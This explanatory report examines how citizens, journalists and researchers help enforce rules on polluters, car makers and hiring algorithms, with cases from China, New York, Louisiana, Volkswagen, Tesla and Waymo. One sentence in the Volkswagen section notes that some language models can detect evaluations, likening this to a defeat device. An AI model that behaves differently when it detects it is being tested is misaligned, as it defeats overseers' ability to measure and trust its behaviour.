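The state had already measured and published the violations that the volunteers complained about, so the complaints added pressure but revealed no new violations, unlike the readings of neighbours who run their own pollution sensors. A bureau that ignored a post could hardly claim that the evidence was unreliable, since it came from the government's own website. Campaigners outside British farms have no such data, so they have to prove what happened before they can embarrass anyone for ignoring it.

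The complaints were also unusually accurate. Volunteers could file each one in less than five minutes only because trained students had already thrown out the false alarms. If the volunteers had complained about every reading above the limit, more than half of their complaints would have failed the students' checks, and officials might soon have stopped paying attention.

Ordinary complaints are harder to trace and verify. During the experiment, other citizens filed 271,859 complaints about pollution, only 2% of which concerned the monitored plants. Most were about bad smells or dirty water near people's homes, which officials often cannot trace to a source. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for language models on environmental enforcement tasks, describes typical complaints as emotional and incomplete, often without a clear place, time or polluter. *Automated Call for Action* (2026),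 which proposes a system for screening possible violations, cites a national Chinese dataset in which inspectors could not verify about a quarter of complaints. The number of complaints also varied with local income and internet access, so it does not reliably show where pollution is worst.

Some Chinese groups already do this outside an experiment. Volunteers from Green Jiangnan, an environmental group in Suzhou, check the public readings every day and report violations. Chao Bo, one of its directors, told Dialogue Earth that bureaus used to be defensive about the reports but now reply in detail. Some local governments pay for verified tips, and Green Jiangnan once received 500 yuan, about $70.

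The political setting may be the hardest part to copy. Chinese officials had strong reasons to fear unrest, and the central government encouraged citizens to report polluters through the channels the volunteers used. The researchers heard of no retaliation against the volunteers, though the three groups that recruited them preferred to remain anonymous. Elected officials might care more about a complaint from a voter, or they might be so used to angry posts that ten likes would not influence them.

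A project described in the International Growth Centre's *Empowering environmental governance with satellite data* may help show how well the findings apply outside China. The Centre, a development research organisation, is supporting a pilot for a randomised trial across several countries, which will compare public and private notifications about pollution seen from satellites. Many poorer countries have few sensors on the ground, so these notifications could give officials information they did not already have.

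## Citizen lawsuits and paid reporting of polluters in the United States

Volunteers in the Chinese experiment could embarrass an environmental bureau, but only the bureau could punish a factory. In the United States, Congress has since 1970 written a "citizen suit" provision into almost every major environmental law, which lets members of the public sue polluters in federal court. New York City pays residents for evidence of pollution, while Louisiana has restricted how residents may use their evidence.

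### Suing under the Clean Water Act

Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, a factory or sewage works needs a permit to discharge waste into a river, and the permit limits what it can discharge. Any "citizen" can sue over a breach. PolicyRisk's *Title 33, §1365* summarises the Act's definition of a citizen as a person or group with an interest that may be harmed.

Federal courts also require plaintiffs to show a personal stake in the case, which lawyers call standing. A group suing over river pollution can meet this requirement through a member who uses the river, without proving that the pollution harmed it. The leading case is *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000). Laidlaw ran a hazardous-waste incinerator in South Carolina that had exceeded its mercury limit 489 times in about eight years. The trial judge found no proof that the mercury had harmed the river, but the Supreme Court let the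 suit go ahead because local members of the environmental groups had stopped fishing and swimming there out of reasonable concern about the pollution.

The Clean Water Act, as published on the legal database Justia, requires plaintiffs to give the alleged violator, the state and the EPA 60 days' notice before suing. During that time the government can take over the case or the company can fix the problem. A real fix may defeat the suit, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that citizens cannot use this Act to sue over violations that are wholly in the past. Chinese factories had a similar chance to fix problems during their month's warning. The Clean Air Act allows suits over past violations if there is evidence that the company repeated them.

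Citizens also cannot sue if the EPA or the state has already gone to court over the same violation and is "diligently prosecuting" the case. The diligence requirement matters because a company might prefer to be sued by a friendly regulator. After the environmental groups gave notice, Laidlaw asked the state to sue it. Laidlaw's lawyer drafted the state's complaint, the company paid the filing fee, and the two sides settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period. The trial judge decided that this was not diligent prosecution and let the groups continue their lawsuit.

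If the plaintiffs win, the court can order the company to comply and fine it for each day of each violation. The legal text *Citizen Suits* puts the maximum at $37,500 a day, which the government has since raised for inflation. The fine goes to the US Treasury, so the plaintiffs don't profit from it, but they can recover their legal costs. Lawyers who are paid only when they win have a reason to choose cases they are very unlikely to lose. The judge fined Laidlaw $405,800, less than half of what he calculated it had saved by breaking the mercury limit, partly because the company also faced a large bill for legal fees.

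### Companies that report their own violations

The safest cases rely on the polluters' own reports. Permit holders must sample their waste water and send the results to the regulator in discharge monitoring reports, often every month. The reports are public, and knowingly falsifying one is a crime. Because a company is liable for exceeding a limit whether or not it meant to, a campaigner can often find a violation by comparing the reported discharges with the permit's limits. To defend itself, the company then has to argue that its own signed report is wrong. Union Oil tried this in the 1980s, blaming sampling errors, and a federal appeals court rejected the defence.

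Like the Chinese volunteers, these plaintiffs mostly apply pressure using evidence that already exists. They also depend on whoever took the samples. A discharge report contains nothing about a pollutant that the permit doesn't cover, and a company that samples dishonestly may look cleaner than an honest competitor.

From 1978 to 1983, citizens sent fewer than 100 notices of intent to sue each year, most of them under the Clean Water Act. Between 1998 and 2003, they sent about 550 a year under federal environmental laws, not counting the Endangered Species Act. Notices are hard to use as a measure of success because one that never leads to a lawsuit may have been baseless, or it may have prompted the company to fix the problem within 60 days. To learn whether the suits make rivers cleaner, researchers would have to compare the discharges of companies that received notices with those of similar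 companies that did not.

Lawyers who defend companies complain that citizen suits have drifted from their original purpose of helping the government enforce the law. They are partly right, because suits that start from discharge reports favour the violations that are easiest to prove, which may not be the most damaging. But the government can take over a case it thinks is important, and the 60-day notice period exists partly to let it do so.

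### Whether the government can stop a citizen's case

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, under the Clean Air Act, alleging that it unlawfully installed and ran dozens of gas turbines to power its Colossus 2 data centre (Law360, *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit*). The evidence needed is fairly simple, because the main complaint is that the turbines have no permit. In 2026 the Trump administration's Justice Department tested the independence of citizen suits by trying to have the case dismissed (Planetizen, *Trump does not have free reign to dismiss Clean Air Act violations*, 2026).

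On 19 October a federal judge in Mississippi refused to let the Justice Department dismiss a citizen suit against xAI. *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a press release from Earthjustice, an environmental law group involved in the suit, quotes the judge as finding no "fairly possible" reading of the Act that would let the government dismiss a citizen suit on its own authority. The Justice Department may join the case, but the judge left open what it could do after that. He also rejected xAI's own attempt to end the suit, but has not yet decided whether the company broke the law.

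If the department had won, the rule about diligent prosecution would have become almost irrelevant, because the government could have blocked a suit without prosecuting anyone. But the ruling comes from a single trial court, and higher courts may disagree.

### Paying New Yorkers to film idling trucks

Since 1971, New York City has banned drivers from idling for more than three minutes. *The Citizens Air Complaint Program* (2025), a slide presentation by supporters of the city's reporting scheme, notes that the original ban allowed citizens to help enforce it. A 2018 law required the city's Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) to encourage citizens to do so. Residents who report a truck or bus receive 25% of the penalty, which ranges from $350 to $2,000, according to McGill (2025), in *New York City residents get paid to report polluting commercial vehicles*. A successful complaint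 therefore pays $87.50 to $500.

To report an idling vehicle in New York City, residents need a video of the engine running for more than three minutes, or more than one minute beside a school, the limits given in Evolv Electric's *New York City Citizen's Idling Complaint*. NYC DEP's *Citizens Air Complaint Program* explains that they can report goods trucks and buses with at least 15 passenger seats, with some exceptions, but not private cars. The rule is unusually easy for outsiders to enforce because it limits how long an engine runs rather than the concentration of pollution in the air, so a phone can record the entire breach.

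The scheme grew quickly. New York City expected a record 90,000 complaints in 2023, according to its *Mayor Adams Calls Out Worst Truck Idling Offenders* (2023). NYC DEP's *Local Law 58 Annual Report Calendar Year 2023* shows that the department issued 72,053 summonses that year, including some that began with calls to 311, the city's general complaints line. By mid-December 2024, the year's total had passed 100,000, according to Streetsblog NYC's *DEP Will Make Idling Complaint Videos Available Online for Violators* (2024).

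Penalties for 2023 came to about $38 million, or roughly $530 per summons. The total isn't enough to determine how many summonses survived a challenge or how much residents earned. It could consist of 19,000 penalties at the $2,000 maximum or far more at lower amounts, and residents get a share only of what the city collects, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Overview of the Citizens Air Complaint Program* (2024). But the rewards are high enough to make reporting a job. Someone who won ten cases a week at the lowest penalty would make about $45,000 a year if the companies paid.

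It is harder to tell whether drivers now idle less, because more people filming would produce more summonses even if idling were falling. The clearest sign of change is that the armoured-car firm Loomis agreed in 2023 to electrify its entire fleet by 2025, after residents had filed 420 complaints. Amazon had by then paid more than $1 million for outstanding violations. That might give a large delivery company a reason to change its practices, or it might just be a cost of doing business in Manhattan.

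### The dispute over paid reporters

Residents film the trucks, but the city still has to check the videos and defend the cases. In March 2025 the DEP's commissioner, Rohit Aggarwala, told the City Council that the scheme took up 94% of administrative staff time and 65% of inspectors' time in the division responsible for air and noise. *Air, noise, and hazardous materials enforcement* (2025), citymeetings.nyc's summary of his testimony, also gives the number of idling complaints processed as just over 24,000, which is hard to reconcile with the city's other totals. Even if the staffing figures are only roughly right, the reward for one type of complaint strongly influences how the agency spends its time. Inspectors who are watching truck videos have less time to investigate problems that carry no reward for reporting, such as noisy building sites or fumes in workshops.

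Aggarwala wanted the council to pass Intro 941, a bill that would have given the city broad powers to disqualify people from filing complaints. Opponents told Streetsblog NYC (*Council Bill Could Chill Citizen Reporting That Dramatically Boosted Idling Enforcement*, 2024) that this would discourage the public from taking part. A city swamped by careless or abusive complaints needs some way to stop them, but this bill would have let the agency that finds the complaints a burden choose whom to exclude, and the people who file the most would have been the obvious targets.

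People who report polluters for a living attract suspicion because they look for violations instead of stumbling on them. But looking for violations also makes them useful, and a video is equally good evidence whatever the motive of the person who filmed it. Payment does expose them to more danger, because filming a truck for three minutes gives an angry driver plenty of time to confront them, and they take that risk every day.

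Since December 2024 companies have been able to watch the complaint videos online, which the city hoped would persuade more of them to admit a violation without a hearing. Complaints must be in English. The DEP says this rule comes from the city's tribunal and prevents mistranslation. The Footprint's *NYC's Air Quality Complaint Program Only Accepts Complaints in English* reports that Justin Sanchez, who represents a largely Spanish-speaking and heavily polluted part of the Bronx on the council, said the rule silences people who are already disenfranchised. In October 2025 Academy Bus was seeking an exemption from the idling ban because it said it had no other way to heat and cool its buses, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Department of Environmental Protection* news page.

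### Louisiana's limits on community air monitoring

People who live beside a chemical plant cannot film ethylene oxide, an invisible gas that causes cancer, so they need measurements. Louisiana's official measurements have large gaps. *Louisiana communities are left in the dark on toxic air* (Alexander, 2026) reports that ten of the state's 25 biggest industrial air polluters had no public monitor within five miles. Three chemicals, including ethylene oxide, account for most of the cancer risk from air pollution in the industrial corridor between Baton Rouge and New Orleans, and the state monitors none of them.

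In 2022 the EPA awarded grants to several Louisiana groups to monitor the air. According to the Environmental Law Institute's *Louisiana's Law Targets Community Air Monitoring* (2024), companies feared the groups would use the results against them and pressed for legislation. In May 2024 the governor signed the Louisiana Community Air Monitoring Reliability Act, which industry groups had helped draft.

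The Act's main rules, which Bookbinder, Harrod and colleagues (2025), in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Support of Their Combined Motion for Summary Judgment*, reproduce in full, are:

- A group that monitors the air in order to allege a violation must use methods that the EPA has approved or set.
- Any release of data must explain its context, limitations and uncertainties.
- Community data alone can never prove that a particular plant broke a rule, even if the group used approved methods.
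- Neither the state nor anyone else may use data that falls short of the Act's standards to support a penalty or an enforcement case.

The Act exempts monitoring by the industrial plants themselves. For everyone else, Bookbinder and colleagues, who represent six community groups challenging the law, cite the state's estimate that approved equipment costs $791,000 per site, plus at least $150,000 a year to run. Putting a station beside each of the ten plants that Alexander identified would cost about $8 million before running costs.

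The lawyers say that groups which break the rules face penalties of up to $32,500 a day, and another $1 million if they do so intentionally. AM 920 The Answer's *Louisiana stifles community air monitoring with threat of million-dollar fines* reported no known case in which the state had pursued these penalties, but the threat deterred some people. Kimbrelle Kyereh, who lives a few hundred feet from chemical storage tanks in St. Rose, told Alexander that she stopped collecting air samples in her yard. Micah 6:8 Mission, a group in the city of Sulphur that had used high-quality monitors paid for by the EPA, stopped posting its data on social media, according to Free Speech Center's *La. law stifles community groups’ air monitoring*.

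### When a cheap measurement is good enough

Supporters of these laws argue that community monitoring is not reliable enough to justify punishing a company. Cheap sensors do have weaknesses. Many estimate the amount of dust or smoke from how particles scatter light, and they can read too high in humid air, which is common in Louisiana. Limits on particles in outdoor air also apply to averages over a day or a year, so a brief spike may not violate them. Even a perfect reading at someone's fence does not show which of several nearby plants released the pollution.

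The Environmental Law Institute, a research organisation, replies that supporters of the Louisiana bill gave no examples of groups using their data misleadingly. Courts already have procedures for excluding weak scientific evidence. The EPA's rules allow enforcement cases to rely on any "credible evidence", not just readings from approved monitors. The agency warned Louisiana during the debate that the bill appeared to conflict with those rules.

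How accurate a measurement needs to be depends on its use. A sensor that reads up to 30% too high cannot prove that the air is 10% over a limit, but a reading of five times the limit gives an official good reason to visit with better equipment and a parent good reason to keep a child with asthma indoors. Louisiana's rule that community data cannot by itself prove a violation is defensible for a cheap sensor, but much less so for an approved monitor that a group has placed right beside a plant. The ban on using other data even "in support of" a case is harder to justify. The Environmental Law Institute thinks it may be broad enough to stop officials from treating a high reading as a reason to investigate.

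Mississippi Free Press' *Grassroots Air Monitoring Helps People Track Pollution in Their Own Backyards* reported that community data had yet to prompt a single investigation by Louisiana's environment department. The data may have been poor, or the department may have ignored good leads. To find out, the department could have checked some high readings with approved equipment to see how many held up.

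The six groups sued in May 2025. They argue that the law violates their rights to free speech and to petition the government, and that it conflicts with the Clean Air Act, partly because it restricts the data they can use in a citizen suit or in the notice required before one. This restriction matters more for air than for water, because plaintiffs in water cases can often rely on a company's discharge reports, while a group worried about a gas that nobody else measures has only its own readings. One of the six, Micah 6:8 Mission, had filed a Clean Water Act suit against Rain CII Carbon in February 2025, according to the court record on PacerMonitor (2025).

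The state says the groups have misread the law. It says the Act controls only what Louisiana accepts as evidence in its own enforcement cases, and people can still collect and publish whatever they like. Bloomberg Law's *Louisiana Defends Law Limiting Community Air Pollution Monitors* (2025) reports that the state repeated this defence in October 2025. A binding ruling that confirmed this reading would give the groups much of what they want, even if they lost the case. Without such a ruling, they point out, a future official could read the Act more strictly and start issuing fines.

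As of June 2026, Public Citizen, which represents the groups, listed no ruling on its case page for *Rise St. James v. Burdette*. Ohio and Kentucky have also passed similar laws with backing from chemical or manufacturing trade groups, Floodlight reported in September 2026, while bills in West Virginia have so far failed to pass.

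## Road tests and owner complaints about cars

In 2014, a university's measurements of three diesel cars led to one of the car industry's biggest scandals. All three models had passed the official emissions test. Two of the cars were Volkswagens, and their software could detect an emissions test.

### How Volkswagen's cars recognised the test

In the official American test, a driver runs the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed schedule of speeds, while instruments analyse the exhaust. The schedule is public, so engineers know exactly what the car will have to do. The car's sensors can also pick up signs that it is on rollers, such as the wheels turning while the steering wheel stays still.

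According to the EPA's notice of violation to Volkswagen, software in the company's cars monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on when these readings matched a test, and turned them down in normal driving. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* says the cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help to form smog. This kind of software is a "defeat device" under American law, which bans it.

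Regulators checked cars after they went on sale, but the EPA tested only a few dozen a year in its own laboratory and otherwise relied on manufacturers' own tests. Neither programme detected Volkswagen's cheating. Repeating the standard test on more cars would not have helped, because the software in its cars would have recognised the test every time.

### Three cars on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired West Virginia University to test how European diesel cars sold in America performed in ordinary driving. The ICCT expected the cars to be clean. The university proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who worked on the project.

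The team checked each car for faults, fitted it with a portable instrument and drove it on motorways, city streets and mountain roads in California. They also drove one car on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Two of the cars also took the official test at the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator. The table shows the nitrogen oxide results from *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014). The university later identified cars A and B as Volkswagens (WVU Today, 2015).

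| | On the road | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Car B | 5 to 20 times the limit | About 37% of the limit |
| Car C | At or below the limit, but about 10 times on hilly rural roads | No test |

The most telling comparison is between the laboratory and road results for the same car, because a broken catalyst would have raised emissions in both. The road tests also began with warm engines, whereas the laboratory test includes a cold start, which normally raises emissions. If anything, the cars should have emitted less on the road. Car C used the same type of pollution control as car B, so its results suggested that a diesel could meet the limit in most real driving.

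Thompson and colleagues warned that their conclusions applied only to these three cars. High emissions on the road did not prove cheating. Diesel cars that had passed laboratory tests in 11 major markets emitted 2.3 times the limit on average in real driving, according to the ICCT. Hills and hard acceleration explain some of the excess, and a reading of 15 to 35 times the limit was mainly a reason to investigate.

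### From measurement to admission

When CARB and the EPA asked Volkswagen for an explanation, the company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update that was supposed to solve the problem, but the regulators kept the case open.

CARB tested the updated cars and found that they still broke the limit on the road. Its engineers then ran the middle part of the standard laboratory test over and over, and emissions rose as the test went on. The regulators told Volkswagen that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained these results, and in September 2015 the company admitted that the cars contained defeat devices (sequence from Biodiesel Magazine). The EPA announced the violation on 18 September (CARB, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*), about 16 months after the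 university's report. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States to buy back cars, compensate owners and reduce pollution.

Outside testing was unusually powerful here because the researchers could obtain and drive the cars without the manufacturer's help, and the law set a numerical limit to compare the results with. But they could not force Volkswagen to explain anything, which took a regulator with its own laboratory and the power to keep next year's cars off the market. Serendipity also played "a major role", according to slides from the university's research centre, CAFEE (2019). If the team had picked three other cars, the fraud might have lasted years longer.

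If a product can detect that it is being tested, the results show only how it behaves during tests. The best remedy is to make tests resemble ordinary use or vary them unpredictably. A week after the announcement, the EPA told manufacturers that it might add tests designed to find defeat devices. AI developers have a similar problem, since some language models can detect evaluations even though nobody programmed them to.

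### Cars that manufacturers certify themselves

Under American emissions rules, a new model needs a government certificate before it goes on sale. Manufacturers themselves certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can check afterwards.

Tesla itself certified the Cybercab, a driverless taxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and put it into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit of the basis for that certification the same day. The agency will consider how far Tesla relied on deciding that some federal safety standards did not apply to the car, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

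The law requires manufacturers to recall cars with dangerous defects, even if the cars meet every standard. An owner who complains therefore doesn't have to show that the certificate was wrong. This gives the owner a big advantage over someone complaining about a farm with an RSPCA label, where bad conditions may comply with the scheme's rules.

Owners can file a complaint with NHTSA online or by phone. Staff screen the complaints for signs of a defect and may open a preliminary evaluation, in which they ask the company for data. If the problem looks serious enough, they start an engineering analysis, a more detailed technical investigation. NHTSA can ask for a recall at either stage. It can order one if the company refuses, but most companies agree before it does.

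Anyone can also petition NHTSA for an investigation, and the agency then has 120 days to grant or refuse the request (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). Ordinary complaints have no such deadline. In September 2026 a petitioner sent the agency links to three videos as evidence that Tesla's robotaxis were speeding near schools. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes, but the agency still has to decide by about 21 January 2027.

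### How NHTSA missed the General Motors defect

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other General Motors cars was too loose. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn it out of position while the car was moving. This cut the engine and made the steering heavy, which could cause a crash, and it also disabled the airbags. General Motors recalled about 2.6 million cars in early 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

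NHTSA had been receiving complaints about these cars for more than a decade. Its staff considered an investigation in 2007 and again in 2010, but decided against it because they saw no clear trend. They also had a 2007 report in which a Wisconsin state trooper connected the switch's position to the airbags' failure in a crash that killed two teenagers, but nobody at the agency followed it up. Owners complained about stalling or about airbags, and few could have known that one part was responsible for both.

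In June 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general published an audit of how NHTSA handled such warnings. One employee initially screened every complaint, about 330 a day in 2014, and set aside roughly 90% of them. Working eight hours a day on nothing else, that employee would have had less than 90 seconds for each complaint. The audit also found that NHTSA trained its screeners too little and analysed manufacturers' safety data poorly. NHTSA accepted all 17 of the audit's recommendations.

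General Motors made the defect harder to find. It had known about problems with the switch for years. When an engineer approved a better version in 2006, the part number stayed the same, so the new and old switches looked identical in records. In 2015 the company paid $900 million to settle criminal charges that included concealing the defect from NHTSA. But the agency could have found the connection with the information it already had. More complaints from owners would have helped little while one person was reading them at that speed.

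### Tesla's driving software

In October 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), covering about 2.88 million cars. FSD can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver has to supervise it and is responsible for obeying the law. The agency had received 58 reports of cars breaking traffic rules with the software on, mostly by running red lights or entering oncoming lanes (NHTSA, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025).

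| | Complaints from owners | Company incident reports and media reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 44 | 14 |
| Crashes | 3 | 11 |
| People injured | 5 | 18 |

Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report certain serious crashes if driver-assistance software was on within 30 seconds of the impact. These reports don't cover cars that run a red light without crashing. Owners did report such cases, and 41 of their 44 complaints involved no crash. Many more probably go unreported, partly because an owner who complains also admits to letting the car break the law.

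About one complaint for every 65,000 cars was enough to start an investigation, partly because the complaints were specific and matched the crash reports. Several incidents had happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA and the state's police and transport authority that the fault might be repeatable. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem at that junction, so a new test there would show little about how the software behaved elsewhere.

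NHTSA is mainly investigating whether drivers had enough warning to step in. In some cases the car stopped properly at a red light and then drove into the junction, which a driver who had just watched it stop would have little reason to expect.

When the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions on 3 December, it had 62 complaints, 14 company reports and 4 media reports, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). News of the investigation may have prompted some of the extra complaints, as publicity did with the PIP breast implants. Only Tesla could provide most of the mileage and crash data NHTSA requested. The agency asked how many miles the cars had driven each month with FSD on, which it needs to calculate a complaint rate. For every crash, it also asked for a timeline from 30 seconds before the first traffic violation, including what the software had detected and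 whether it had warned the driver.

Tesla was supposed to answer by 19 January 2026. A week before the deadline, it asked for more time, saying it had 8,313 records left to check by hand and could check about 300 a day (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026). NHTSA moved the deadline for most answers to 23 February, and Electrek (2026) reported a further extension to 9 March for the crash data. In March, NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April to submit its answer about software changes.

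In early September 2026, nearly 11 months after it began, the investigation was still a preliminary evaluation and had not led to a recall, according to the Chinese news site Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). Another federal investigation of FSD, which concerns sun glare, fog and dust, had reached the engineering stage in March. It was based on nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, and NHTSA counted no owner complaints. This might mean that NHTSA gives crashes more weight than complaints, but the second investigation had also started a year earlier.

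### Did the problem come back?

It is hard to tell whether Tesla has fixed the faults that owners complained about. In August 2026 a driver said that a recent version of FSD had failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly driven into a train (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*). NHTSA had added railway crossings to its investigation the previous December. This is one driver's account, but the agency needs to compare complaints like it with Tesla's data.

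The incident reports also include details that witnesses cannot see. On 22 August 2026, a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed Phillip Eastman, an oncoming driver. Police said the driver of the Tesla had lost control, and press coverage did not mention any software. However, Tesla's report to NHTSA listed driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". Lambert found this by matching news of crashes to the federal records (*Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, 2026). He had earlier done the same for a Tesla that ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man (*A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, 2026).

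In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases from the same records. Parts of the records are redacted, so the journalists could say only that either FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, was on. "Engaged" also doesn't mean that the software caused the crash. The driver may have overridden it a few seconds earlier, or another car may have been at fault.

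Outsiders who use these reports also depend on Tesla to file them on time. The federal order gives companies one or five days, depending on the crash, but NHTSA found many Tesla reports that arrived several months or more after the crash. It opened a separate investigation into the delays, according to Neowin's *NHTSA opens fresh investigation into Tesla*.

### Waymo and the school buses

A robotaxi has no driver who can complain about it, and its passengers may be looking at their phones. The best evidence about Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, came from people its cars drove past. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus, and NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October.

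The Austin school district then provided a much fuller record. Its buses already carried cameras to catch drivers who passed illegally, and the district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. The district said five of the violations happened after Waymo told it about software changes meant to solve the problem. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, but the company refused. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more violations by Waymo cars.

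This footage has advantages over most of the outside evidence in earlier cases. The cameras ran on ordinary school days and recorded every kind of car, so nobody had picked the scenes to embarrass Waymo. Each recording showed the bus's signals and the car in the same place at a known time, which is almost everything needed to prove the violation. The district also had good reason to keep the cameras running after Waymo announced a repair.

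Waymo filed a recall on 10 December 2025, about two months after NHTSA opened its evaluation. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026). No car had to go to a garage because the remedy was a software update, which Waymo said it had finished installing on 17 November. The recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. By the usual measures, outside evidence succeeded quickly in this case.

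But the reports continued. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first evaluation and opened a recall query, a new investigation into whether the remedy had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, about three-quarters of those Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre (2026), *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when the repair was supposedly complete.

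If those reports are accurate, the update did not eliminate the problem, but it may have reduced it. Waymo finished the update only about three months into the school year, and the agency then had most of another year to collect reports. If, hypothetically, the agency knew of 20 incidents from the first three months and 30 from the next nine months of school, most would have come after the update even though the monthly rate had halved. Schools were also watching for Waymo cars by then, so they may have caught a larger share of violations.

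Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and issues one. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the remedy was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the public filing hides the total number of incidents, so outsiders cannot tell whether incidents have become rarer.

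## New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city was trying to bring companies' hiring software into view, since nobody can film it rejecting an applicant the way school bus cameras in Austin could film Waymo's cars breaking the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, and received two in two years.

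### What the law requires

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city. Software that scores CVs or ranks candidates can count if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this test under the DCWP's rules if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

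The same program can therefore be covered at one company and exempt at another. Suppose two companies rent the same CV-scoring tool, and its score makes up 40% of each applicant's total mark. At the first, three other criteria count for 20% each, so the score carries the most weight and the law applies. At the second, an interview also counts for 40%. Because the score doesn't outweigh the interview, the law doesn't apply unless the company uses the score to overrule its staff.

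A covered employer must hire an independent auditor every year to test the tool for bias, and post a summary of the results on its website. It must also notify applicants at least 10 business days before using the tool, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The notice has to describe what the tool assesses and explain how to request a different kind of assessment. But the employer can refuse the request unless another law requires an alternative, for example because of a disability, according to *Null Compliance*, a study by Wright and colleagues (2024) of how employers responded to the law. If the employer refuses, an applicant who distrusts the tool may have to look for a job elsewhere.

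Penalties under Local Law 144 range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. Unlike the Clean Water Act, the law gives the public no right to sue, so only the city can punish an employer for breaking it.

### What a bias audit measures

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a job that attracts 100 men and 100 women.

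| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 100 |
| Selected by the tool | 50 | 40 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 40% |
| Impact ratio | 50 ÷ 50 = 1.0 | 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8 |

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Auditors calculate it for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, calls this guideline "merely a rule of thumb". With only 100 applicants in each group, even a fair tool could easily produce the gap in the table by chance.

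Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 complies with it by publishing the figure, although other laws against discrimination still apply. A published audit shows only that somebody calculated the ratios, though some early news reports said the law made companies prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist".

Even the ratios can be misleading, because they depend on applicants stating their sex and race. Suppose another 50 people applied for the job in the table without stating their sex, and the tool selected 10 of them. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate would be 50 out of 150, or 33%, and the impact ratio would drop to 0.67. If all 50 were men, both sexes would have a rate of 40% and the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data in the real audits could often be hiding violations of the four-fifths rule.

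For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median, which may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and half of each group scores above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 and 80 of them are men, men are four times as likely as women to get an interview.

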